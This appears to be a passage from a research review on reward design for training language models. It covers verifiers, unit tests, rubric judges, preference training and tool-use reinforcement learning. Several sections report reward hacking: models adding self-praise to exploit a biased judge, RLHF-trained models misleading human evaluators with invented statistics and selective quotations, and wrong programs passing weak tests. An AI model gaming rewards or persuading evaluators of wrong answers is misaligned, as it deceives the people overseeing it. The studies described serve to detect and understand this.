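Once an answer key exists, comparing an answer with it takes almost no work, but the same answer can be written in many forms. If the key has 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a strict comparison rejects a correct answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that rule-based verifiers often make this kind of error in mathematics, especially as the model in training gets stronger.

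A language model can compare the two answers instead. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares rewards from a rule-based checker and from model-based checkers by training the same small base model with each. A strong model-based checker mattered most when the answers were hard to verify. Many answers in one of the two training sets were plain numbers from mathematics competitions, which a rule can check well.

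Model-based checkers are more accurate than rules on fixed collections of answers, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* finds them more vulnerable to reward hacking, a weakness that tests on such collections do not reveal. The training reward can therefore rise without a matching rise in real performance. The paper recommends rules wherever they work well, and a combination of rules and models elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a combination in which a fast rule scores every answer and a small language model rechecks the ones the rule rejects. The recheck can recover correct answers, but it can also let wrong ones through.

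A perfect comparison can still reward a lucky guess or a flawed argument. *Checking the Checkers* counts a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive only if the reward is supposed to measure valid reasoning.

For programs, the training system runs the code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The conventional reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) also considers a reward equal to the share of tests passed. With this reward, a group of rollouts with no fully correct program can still have unequal scores and so give a training signal, but the signal partly favours incorrect programs.

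A test suite misses some bugs, and it misses the same ones every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined how this affects training. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same problems in two ways, once with the original tests from MBPP, a standard collection, and once with a much larger set of extra tests. They ran each version five times for 400 steps. When they audited the rewarded programs that counted as false positives, about 48% were actually wrong, and the rest reflected quirks of the test suites. However, the share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The better tests removed the inflation from the scores but improved the model's ability only a little.

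*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a more severe effect. Its developers mixed in problems with weak tests in one experiment, and problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution in another. Both kinds of error made training settle early on a worse policy or collapse. The two results need not conflict, because the AceReason team added the faulty problems deliberately, while the MBPP study used the errors already in an existing test suite and trained a small model for a short time.

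Generating more tests can also create false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the new tests caught a wrong program but had inputs that took so long to process that most correct solutions also timed out. Its remedy is to run generated tests on solutions already labelled correct and drop the tests that too many of those solutions fail.

Proof checkers are stricter. In a language such as Lean, the checker verifies that every step of a proof follows from the rules, so a wrong proof is very unlikely to pass. A plan validator similarly checks whether a sequence of actions is legal and reaches its goal. The weak point is the translation into the formal language, because the checker will accept a correct proof even if the formal statement differs from the intended theorem. The model must also write out steps that a human mathematician would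 skip.

### Rubrics and model judges

Most requests have no answer key and no tests. For a question about treating a mild burn, developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "recommends cool running water" and "explains when to see a doctor". A language model then judges whether the reply meets each one. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the common approach, the reward is the weighted fraction of the criteria that the judge finds satisfied:

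$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the judge considers criterion $k$ met and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A person or another model has to write the criteria for each prompt, and the judge has to read every rollout. This is much cheaper than asking people, but Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that model judges have biases. For example, they tend to prefer their own output, and the order in which they see two answers can change the verdict.

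A rubric can fail because the judge wrongly ticks a criterion or because the criteria leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two failures on medical and scientific questions. With weak judges, the training score rose, but the gains did not carry over to a panel of stronger models from other families. Better judges greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Even with better judges, training made replies more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant, and evaluators scoring without the rubric rated them worse overall. This would make sense if most criteria reward a reply for mentioning something, because a longer reply has more chances to mention it, and an extra false sentence lowers the score only if some criterion penalizes it. The panel also consisted of models, so it may miss some of the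 same errors as the judges.

In ordinary training it is hard to tell when hacking begins, because nobody has a trustworthy score to compare with the judge's. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known flaw. They scored each reply with two judges, both running the model Qwen3.5-27B. One applied the rubric in the usual way. The other looked only for a chosen feature, such as a sentence in which the reply praises itself, and returned $b=1$ if it found the feature and $b=0$ if not. The training reward was

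$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b.$$

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. For each task, they planted one of four features at a time: particular words, a fixed output format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. In six of the eight runs, the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model never adopted the feature.

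Self-praise did the most harm. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean reward, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On the instruction-following test IFBench, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares answers, did not show this harm. The self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5 there, against 10.3 before training and 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator in that test rewards some of the same features.

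To find when the hacking began, they tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring replies that contained the feature. They defined the onset as the first step at which both had passed set thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common result. Onsets ranged from step 68, for blessings in health answers, to step 478, for self-praise in the instruction task.

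The model tended to exploit a feature sooner when that feature was more closely associated with good replies early in training. To measure this association over the first 60 steps, the researchers divided the odds that a good reply contained the feature by the odds for a poor reply. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 on the two tasks, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Blessings in health answers had a ratio of 1.02, and particular words had ratios of 0.91 and 1.09. The model began exploiting these features between steps 68 and 116. Training reinforces any habit that accompanies good replies, so the model soon produces such a feature often enough for the bonus to matter. The evidence is limited to six runs of one small model, but the order was the same within each task.

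Wang and colleagues also built an agent, a language model with analysis tools, to find the onset from the training logs alone. It could read the prompts, replies, rubrics and training scores, but not the clean scores. The agent compared replies from early and late in training, identified a possible shortcut, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down the step at which it took hold. The best version missed the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, and 82 of those came from the format run, where the onset was gradual and hard to date. Two simpler monitors that checked the logs one step at a time detected nothing in three of the six runs. These experiments show how hacking develops, but they don't measure how common it is, because the flaw was planted and generously rewarded. Wang and colleagues do cite several earlier training projects in which self-praise, flattery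 and padding appeared without a planted flaw.

Two proposed defences make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, the same part for all rollouts on one prompt, so that a fixed template is less likely to earn a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks every criterion it can with ordinary code and shows the judge only the text needed to assess the rest. Neither defence can add a criterion that the rubric's writers never thought of.

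### Human preference over the final answer

People can compare two answers without an answer key or a list of criteria, so preference is the most widely applicable source of a score. It is also the only one of these methods that is RLHF in the strict sense. The comparisons are expensive, but developers need only enough to train a reward model, which then scores the answers.

An early experiment applied this to a model that used a tool. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each turn the model received a summary of the current page and issued a command, such as searching with Bing, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

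The references were meant to help the judges, because checking whether a quoted source supports a claim is much easier than checking the claim without one, which takes research and often expertise. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers with their references. They first trained the model to imitate the demonstrations, then trained a reward model on the comparisons.

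The reward model had two uses. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, in which the model browsed, answered, and received the reward model's score at the end, with a penalty at each token for drifting from the imitation model. Apart from that penalty, this was already an outcome reward for a long sequence of tool calls. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, without further training.

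Best-of-$n$ worked better than reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the answers of the largest reinforcement-learning model to those of the imitation model 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When the reward model chose one of 64 answers from the imitation model, evaluators preferred the chosen answer 68% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little further benefit, so the team left reinforcement learning out of the final system.

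Evaluators preferred the final system's answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Imitation alone should not be expected to beat the people it imitates, so the human comparisons used to train the reward model probably helped. Reinforcement learning gained less from them than best-of-64 selection did. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that 64 attempts can visit many more pages, and that the reward model had seen few answers from models trained by reinforcement learning, which made it easier for those models to exploit. However, reinforcement learning adds no computation when the model is in use, while best-of-64 needs 64 browsing sessions for each question.

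WebGPT is weak evidence that rewarding the outcome teaches tool use, because the untrained model did not know the format of the commands and learned to browse from the demonstrations. The results on truthfulness are more encouraging. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. But access to a search engine may explain much of that improvement. Nakano and colleagues also warned that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that evaluators will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

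*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tested whether a preference reward can train a model to write out its reasoning before answering, which WebGPT did not do. The model writes a long reasoning trace and then a reply, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores only the reply. The prompts were about 7,500 ordinary user requests. In the main experiments, the models first trained on about 6,000 cold-start examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked to produce a simulated trace before each reply.

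For every model that wrote a trace, the researchers trained a control model in the same way, with the same replies from Gemini but without the traces. The table gives scores after GRPO, first for the model without a trace and then for the model with one. The chat score averages three tests in which language models judge the replies. PopQA tests recall of facts about less famous subjects, and MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

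| Starting model | Chat average | PopQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 24.5 → 30.3 | 61.2 → 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 24.4 → 22.8 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 31.8 → 34.0 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 21.9 → 22.5 | 73.1 → 71.5 |

Writing a trace improved the chat average in all four cases, by three to eight points. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 50.4 on the chat test WildBench, above OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at 46.2. Another language model compared traces from before and after the reinforcement learning. It found that the trained model worked through a checklist of sections less often, and more often listed constraints, grouped ideas and returned to earlier parts of the plan. This tentatively supports the claim about planning, but it doesn't show that the plans improved the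 replies.

The results for factual accuracy are mixed. PopQA rose in three of the four comparisons, while MMLU-Redux fell in three. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 36.4 on PopQA, higher than either version trained from it. A reward model that better captured human preference was not a better measure of correctness. Bhaskar and colleagues say that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat, but when they used a newer and stronger one with the Llama base model, the chat average rose from 35.4 to 39.0 and MMLU-Redux fell from 61.7 to 47.7. PopQA improved in the same run, so the training did not simply erase knowledge.

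### When the judge rewards what sounds right

Critics of preference training have long argued that it teaches a model to convince people, whether or not its answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose tasks with known answers to measure human approval and correctness separately. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained two versions of the model with PPO, one against a reward model based on general chat preferences and the other against a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments. Then 35 evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

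Evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model and 6.0 points with the specialized one, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialized one. The trained model supported its choices with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. With the specialized reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing, misjudging 58.5% of the outputs.

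A second experiment, on programming, gave a similar result: evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, rather than using a preference score, because their evaluators typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The trained model wrote wrong programs that passed such tests and were harder to read. The experiment is therefore as much a case of weak unit tests as of human preference.

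*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts serious doubt on the passage experiment. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could score how an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The model in training was given only the first few hundred tokens of passages that ran to about 5,000. GPT-4o, used as a checker, rated 86 to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, almost every time. In the programming experiment, about a third of the prompts were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

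They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. They described the effect of the full passage as very large, since the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance without it. But even without the full passage, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot fully explain that pattern.

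Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept the general argument that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. That fairly describes much human feedback, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages. The original experiment is therefore evidence that training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate when the reward model cannot check the facts. The corrected run, which gave the reward model the passage, is evidence that a preference score can also teach a model to answer correctly.

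## Training tool calls by the final answer alone

WebGPT learned to use its browser mainly by imitating people. In 2025, several research groups tried a simpler method on newer models. They let the model call a tool while it reasoned and based the reward only on whether its final answer was right.

### A rollout with a search engine

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained open models to answer factual questions with the help of a search engine. Their prompt asks the model to reason first, to write a search query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge, and to write its final answer between two other markers. A rollout runs as follows:

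1. The model writes until it completes a query or an answer.
2. If it has written a query, generation pauses. The training program extracts the query, sends it to the search engine, and adds the top three passages to the text between markers of their own.
3. Generation resumes from the longer text, and the model can search again or answer.
4. If the model stops without completing either, the program adds a short sentence, phrased as the model's own, that admits the mistake and announces another try.
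5. The rollout ends when the model answers or has taken four actions.

A rule then scores the answer 1 if it exactly matches the key and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no separate reward for searching, writing good queries or following the format. The policy gradient uses only this score and the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. The training system therefore doesn't need to calculate how a small change in a query would change the search results, which it couldn't do because the search engine is an ordinary program.

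One question asked for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained with similar reinforcement learning but without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model looked up the fragrance, found that it belonged to Britney Spears, and looked up her birthplace, which is McComb, Mississippi. It then ran a third search, for the location of McComb, before giving the right answer. The third search looks more like a wasted call than the model verifying its conclusion, as Jin and colleagues interpret it, because the model writes in the trace that it still needs to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is.

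### Leaving the tool's output out of the update

After three searches, much of the text in a rollout comes from Wikipedia. Write $I_t=1$ if the model wrote token $t$ and $I_t=0$ if the tool returned it. The log-probability of the whole rollout $y$ for question $x$ is then

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_t I_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_t(1-I_t)\log p_{\mathrm{tool}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The model's parameters $\theta$ appear only in the first sum. The second sum describes how the search engine behaves, so its gradient is zero and the policy gradient becomes

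$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t I_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The factor $I_t$ is the loss mask. The training code has to apply it explicitly because the network computes a probability for every token, including those the program pasted in. Without the mask, training would raise the probability of the model writing the retrieved passages itself after a right answer and lower it after a wrong one, even though the model didn't choose those words. The passages stay in the context, so the model's later tokens still depend on them.

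Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training the base model Qwen2.5-7B with and without it. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without, and the mask helped on every set. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the averages were 30.3% and 26.2%, but the masked model did slightly worse on two sets. Jin and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent, which is true only of the larger model. The effects are large for a change that adds no data or new reward, and later projects on tool use have generally adopted the mask.

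### Answering questions by looking things up

Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, three of the seven sets, contain general questions that often need only one fact. The other four, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Musique and Bamboogle, require combining several facts. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the other five sets test whether the skill transfers. The search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

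The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that exactly match the reference answer. In the second row, the program searches once, using the question as the query, and gives the model the results. The third row uses Search-o1, in which the model searches while it reasons but has not been trained to do so.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | Musique | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
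| Direct answer, no search | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| One automatic search | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| Search while reasoning, untrained | 44.3 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

The trained model beat both an untrained model with the same search engine and a model trained on the same questions without a search engine. This is good evidence that a reward on the final answer can teach a model to search. The untrained model did worse when it chose its own searches than when the program searched once for it, and training reversed that. The number of searches per question also rose during training.

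Compared with a single automatic search, the score improved slightly on TriviaQA and more than tripled on Musique. This makes sense, because a search for the text of the fragrance question is unlikely to return a page about the singer's birthplace. The model has to read the first result before it can write the second query.

Model size also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter base model scored 8.8% on Bamboogle after training with search, compared with 22.4% after training without it. The instruction-tuned version of the same model did better with search, scoring 26.4% compared with 19.2% without it.

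Some of the gain over the untrained models probably comes from learning how to phrase an answer. The smaller model scored 13.4% when it answered directly but only 1.5% when it reasoned step by step first. Reasoning is unlikely to have made it lose that much knowledge, so many of its answers were probably in a form that exact matching rejects. Comparing the last two rows of the table avoids this problem, because both models had learned the expected form from the same reward, and shows a 15.5-point gain from search.

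PopQA scores are relevant to the claim about truthfulness. In Tülu 3, they barely changed through all the stages of training. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning brought the model to 20.2% without search and 45.7% with search. Most of the improvement therefore came from reading the answer rather than recalling it better.

The scores don't show whether the model made fewer false statements, because exact matching gives zero both to a wrong answer and to an admission of ignorance. The reward also ignores whether the passages support the answer. Because Wikipedia is fairly reliable, the experiment gives little indication of how well models would handle pages on the open web that are false or contradict one another.

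Even within Wikipedia, retrieving more text did not always improve accuracy, which was 37.5% when each search returned one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that the model learns from irrelevant passages during training not to rely on search results.

### Replacing hand calculation with code

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a code interpreter for competition mathematics. When the model finished a block of code, generation paused, the interpreter ran the block, and the training program inserted the output or error message into the text. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with nothing extra for code that ran. As in Search-R1, a mask excluded the interpreter's output from the update.

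Feng and colleagues gave the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a cold start by training it on worked solutions before the reinforcement learning began. They took existing solutions written entirely in text, automatically replaced the hand calculations with code and its output, and kept the rewritten solutions that ended in the correct answer. For a fair comparison, they also trained the same model with text alone, including a text-only cold start. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over 32 runs of the exam.

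| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | not reported |
| Cold start only, with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning, with code | 67.0 | 49.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of the model that could already run code by 26 points. That model finished 27 points above the text-only model, after 400 training steps compared with the text-only model's 1,080. The gain and the lead were both about half as large on AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1 had done better on AIME 2024 a few months earlier, so these results are useful for the comparison, not as a record.

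The text-only result looks low, however. Yu and colleagues' DAPO system reached 50% on AIME 2024 without tools, starting from the base version of the same 32-billion-parameter model. The advantage of code over DAPO is 17 points, which is still substantial. The cold starts for the text-only and code-using models also used different traces, so the interpreter was not the only difference between them.

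One AIME problem shows how code can replace long hand calculations. It asks for a sum computed from the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked through pages of remainders in text alone and arrived at 5,624. That number has the required property, but so does 5,694, because 2 and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 7. After training, the model wrote a short loop that tried the digits from the largest down and found 5,694.

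Over the reinforcement learning, the average trace shrank from roughly 10,000 tokens to 6,000, whereas R1-Zero's traces, written without tools, had grown during training. The share of responses that contained code rose to nearly 98%, and the average amount of code grew almost fivefold. The model also began to use code earlier in its responses. These changes suggest that it learned to give the interpreter whole parts of a problem instead of just isolated calculations.

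Feng and colleagues also report that the model learned to correct its own code. In their example, a program about making change with coins failed because it called an undefined function. The model read the error message, wrote "Oops", and produced a version with the definition. They say that no training data explicitly taught this, and the reward did not depend on it. They do not report how often such corrections occurred before and after training. Long mathematical traces often contain remarks such as "wait, let me recompute", so the model may have learned to correct itself during its cold start and then applied this to a new kind of error.

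### A calculator in a number puzzle

ReTool does not show how much of the improvement came from better tool use and how much from better reasoning in general. *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026), a preprint, offers a cleaner comparison, but only on one arithmetic task, the Countdown puzzle. The model receives three or four numbers and must use each exactly once in an expression that equals a target number. For example, it can make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48 by writing (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). A program checks the final expression.

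They trained models with and without a calculator, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on the final answer. Both reinforcement learning runs lasted 100 steps and used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that uses the average score of the other rollouts in the group as each rollout's baseline. The table gives the success rate of single attempts on 1,024 new puzzles, as a percentage.

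| Stage | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| After worked examples | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 56.6 |

Reinforcement learning added 24 points without the calculator and 21 points with it. If the reward had mainly taught the model to use the calculator better, the gain with the calculator should have been larger. The calculator added 9 points after the worked examples and 6 after reinforcement learning. So on this task the two improvements roughly add up, and most of what the model learned from the reward had little to do with the tool.

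The sample traces support this. Without a calculator, the trained model failed all 16 attempts at the puzzle above because it kept trying subtractions such as 99 − 48 and never combined the right pairs. The model with a calculator solved it in 4 of 16. In the successful trace that Xu and Wang print, the model found the expression and worked out the result itself, then called the calculator to confirm it. The worked examples had taught this pattern, since the researchers had added a confirming call to every solution that was already correct. During reinforcement learning, the average number of calls rose from below one per rollout to about one. Xu and Wang conclude that the reward encourages effective tool use, but the figures are equally consistent with a model that has learned to finish with a routine check.

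A calculator may not help much with Countdown, because the sums are small and the hard part is deciding which numbers to combine. An interpreter can search through thousands of combinations by itself, as it did for the AIME problem, so a model has more to learn about using it.

Changing the training algorithm helped more than adding the calculator. With DAPO, the model with the calculator reached 66.0% after 6.3 hours of training, while a 200-step RLOO run took 16.2 hours and reached only 60.7%. Dynamic sampling discarded 60.7% of the groups in the DAPO run.

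The improvement nearly disappears when the model gets 16 attempts at each puzzle. It solved 73.7% of puzzles at least once (pass@16) before reinforcement learning and 76.6% after training with DAPO. Training made the model much more reliable on puzzles it could already solve some of the time, but only slightly widened the range of puzzles it could solve.

### Getting the first calls to appear

A reward on the final answer can reinforce useful tool calls only if some rollouts contain them. Jin and colleagues relied on the prompt alone to elicit them, which worked even for base models, perhaps because a search call is only a phrase between two markers. ReTool and the Countdown study used a cold start, which requires a set of suitable traces.

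Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, propose a method between these two, called ICRL. At the start of reinforcement learning, every prompt contains three worked examples of a question answered with searches. The researchers later reduce this to two, and then to none. The model never trains on the examples directly. They make it more likely to write well-formed calls, and the reward then reinforces the calls in successful rollouts. The method needs only three examples, which another language model, GPT-5.2, wrote.

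The number of valid tool calls kept rising after the last examples were removed from the prompt, so the model no longer depended on the examples. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 49.1% on five sets of questions, compared with 38.2% for Search-R1. However, the Search-R1 scores are those published by Jin and colleagues, whose model searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while Ye and colleagues used live Google results. The better search engine could account for much of the difference.

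Their comparison with ReTool has a similar flaw. They report that Qwen3-8B scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 when trained with ICRL and 67.0% when trained with ReTool. The second figure is identical to Feng and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older and larger model. ICRL clearly produced a model that can use code, but these results don't establish that three examples can replace a cold start.

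The schedule for removing the examples made a large difference. Going from three examples to two to none gave 75.4% on TriviaQA. Adding a one-example stage between two and none gave 20.8%, about half of what the untrained model scores without any search. Ye and colleagues suggest the extra stage encouraged the model to stop searching too early, since more than 80% of its answers came within two rounds of search. But a score that far below the untrained model's could also mean the run went wrong for some other reason, and it would take repeated runs to find out.

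ICRL's reward also depends on more than the final answer. Correctness counts for 80% of it and format for 20%, and the format score includes a small deduction for never searching. The deduction is only 0.02 of the total reward, but GRPO can magnify it. If all eight rollouts on a question are correct and well formed but one did not search, seven receive a reward of 1 and one receives 0.98. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the eighth. The reward therefore trains the model to search even on questions it can already answer from memory.

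### Scoring the calls themselves

In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue that matching the final answer is too coarse a signal for tool use in general. An assistant may have many tools, each with several named arguments, and may need to call more than one at each step. A reward for the final result does not show which tool or argument was wrong. They therefore use a process reward that scores each call against a known correct one.

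For a single call, the model can earn one point for the name of the tool, up to one point for the names of the arguments, and one point for each correct value. The total, $r$, is then rescaled by the maximum possible, $r_{\max}$:

$$R_{\mathrm{correct}}=6\,\frac{r}{r_{\max}}-3.$$

Suppose the correct call is to a weather tool, with the city "Paris" and the date "tomorrow". The model gets the tool and city right but names the second argument "day" instead of "date". It earns 1 point for the tool and 1 for the value "Paris". The two calls contain three different argument names and share one, so it earns a third of a point for names. That makes 2.33 points out of 4, or a reward of 0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3. (A correctly formatted response earns one more point.) An all-or-nothing reward would give this call −3, the same as a call to the wrong tool with meaningless arguments.

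Qian and colleagues trained several small models on 4,000 examples and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well a model selects and calls tools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 42.0% to 58.4%, while supervised training on the same examples lowered its score to 36.5%. In a comparison on three smaller models, the detailed reward beat an all-or-nothing match by 9.5 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 8.2 on Llama-3.2-3B, but by only 1.6 on Qwen2.5-3B.

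This comparison supports giving partial credit for a call, but it does not test whether a reward on the final answer is too coarse, because the all-or-nothing version also scored the calls and no model in the comparison learned from the final answer alone. Search-R1 and ReTool are evidence that a final-answer reward can be enough for one tool with one simple kind of input. With dozens of tools and several arguments each, a model is much less likely to complete a task by chance early in training, so partial credit becomes more valuable.

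The skill carried over to a task scored only on the final answer. When Qian and colleagues gave their models a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 20.8% to 44.0% and the 3-billion-parameter model from 52.0% to 60.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model, which already scored 69.6%, rose only to 72.0%.

Their results also suggest that a cold start does not always help. Reinforcement learning brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 58.4% on the leaderboard without a cold start, but to only 39.3% when the model had first trained on 400 worked examples. Qian and colleagues think the examples led the model to memorize patterns, which then limited what it could learn from the reward. In ReTool, by contrast, the cold start alone raised the AIME 2024 score by 14 points. One likely reason for the difference is that instruction-tuned models can already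 write a simple tool call, but solving a long problem with a mixture of reasoning and code was new to them.

Scoring the calls requires someone to supply the correct call for every step. It can also penalize a model for a good alternative. Searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" and "where was Britney Spears born" would probably find the same page, but a reward that compares argument values would give credit only for the one in the reference. A reward based on the final answer gives credit for any sequence of calls that leads to the correct answer.

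A reward for the final answer covers the whole sequence of calls, whereas Qian and colleagues split longer tasks into single steps for training. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved only 18% of the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, up from 4% before training, so getting individual calls right is evidently not enough to finish a long task.

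## Tool overuse, invented tools and training collapse

Search-R1 and ReTool showed that a reward on the final answer can teach a model to call a tool, but this reward doesn't penalize tool calls. If one rollout reaches the right answer after five searches and another reaches it from memory, both get the same advantage, so training reinforces the five searches as it would any other unnecessary step in a correct trace.

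### Needless calls

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) repeated ReTool's training on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and tracked how often the models called tools. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of turns with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during reinforcement learning. The counts rose above the paper's upper estimate of how many calls a correct answer needs. Some of the added calls may still have been useful, since ReTool's accuracy rose along with its use of code.

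Models that work with images sometimes drift toward fewer tool calls instead. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model, trained on accuracy alone, that often skipped its image tools and guessed from the original picture. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent gradually stopped using its tools during training, yet finished about 1% ahead of an identical agent that had never had them. The paper concludes that the early calls helped the agent learn, though a gap that small could be chance. When only the answer is rewarded, it seems the number of tool calls can either rise or fall during training.

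A small penalty per call is the obvious remedy, but it causes trouble early in training, when the model fails most questions. Normally a group of eight wrong rollouts gives no signal. Suppose each call lowers the reward by 0.01, and four of the eight wrong rollouts made one call while the other four made none. GRPO magnifies this small difference, as it can with ICRL's small deduction for never searching. The rollouts that made a call get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, the same as if four rollouts had been wrong and four right. Enough groups like this will teach the model to avoid tools before it has learned what they are good for.

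Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, also object that uniform penalties discourage exploration on the hard questions where tools are most useful. Their method, EAPO, tries to penalize only the calls the model didn't need. Ordinary rollouts contain little evidence of which calls those are, because a model trained with tools rarely attempts a question without them. EAPO therefore makes the model work without tools in at least 2 of the 16 rollouts on each question, by forbidding tools in the prompt and disabling them in the training program.

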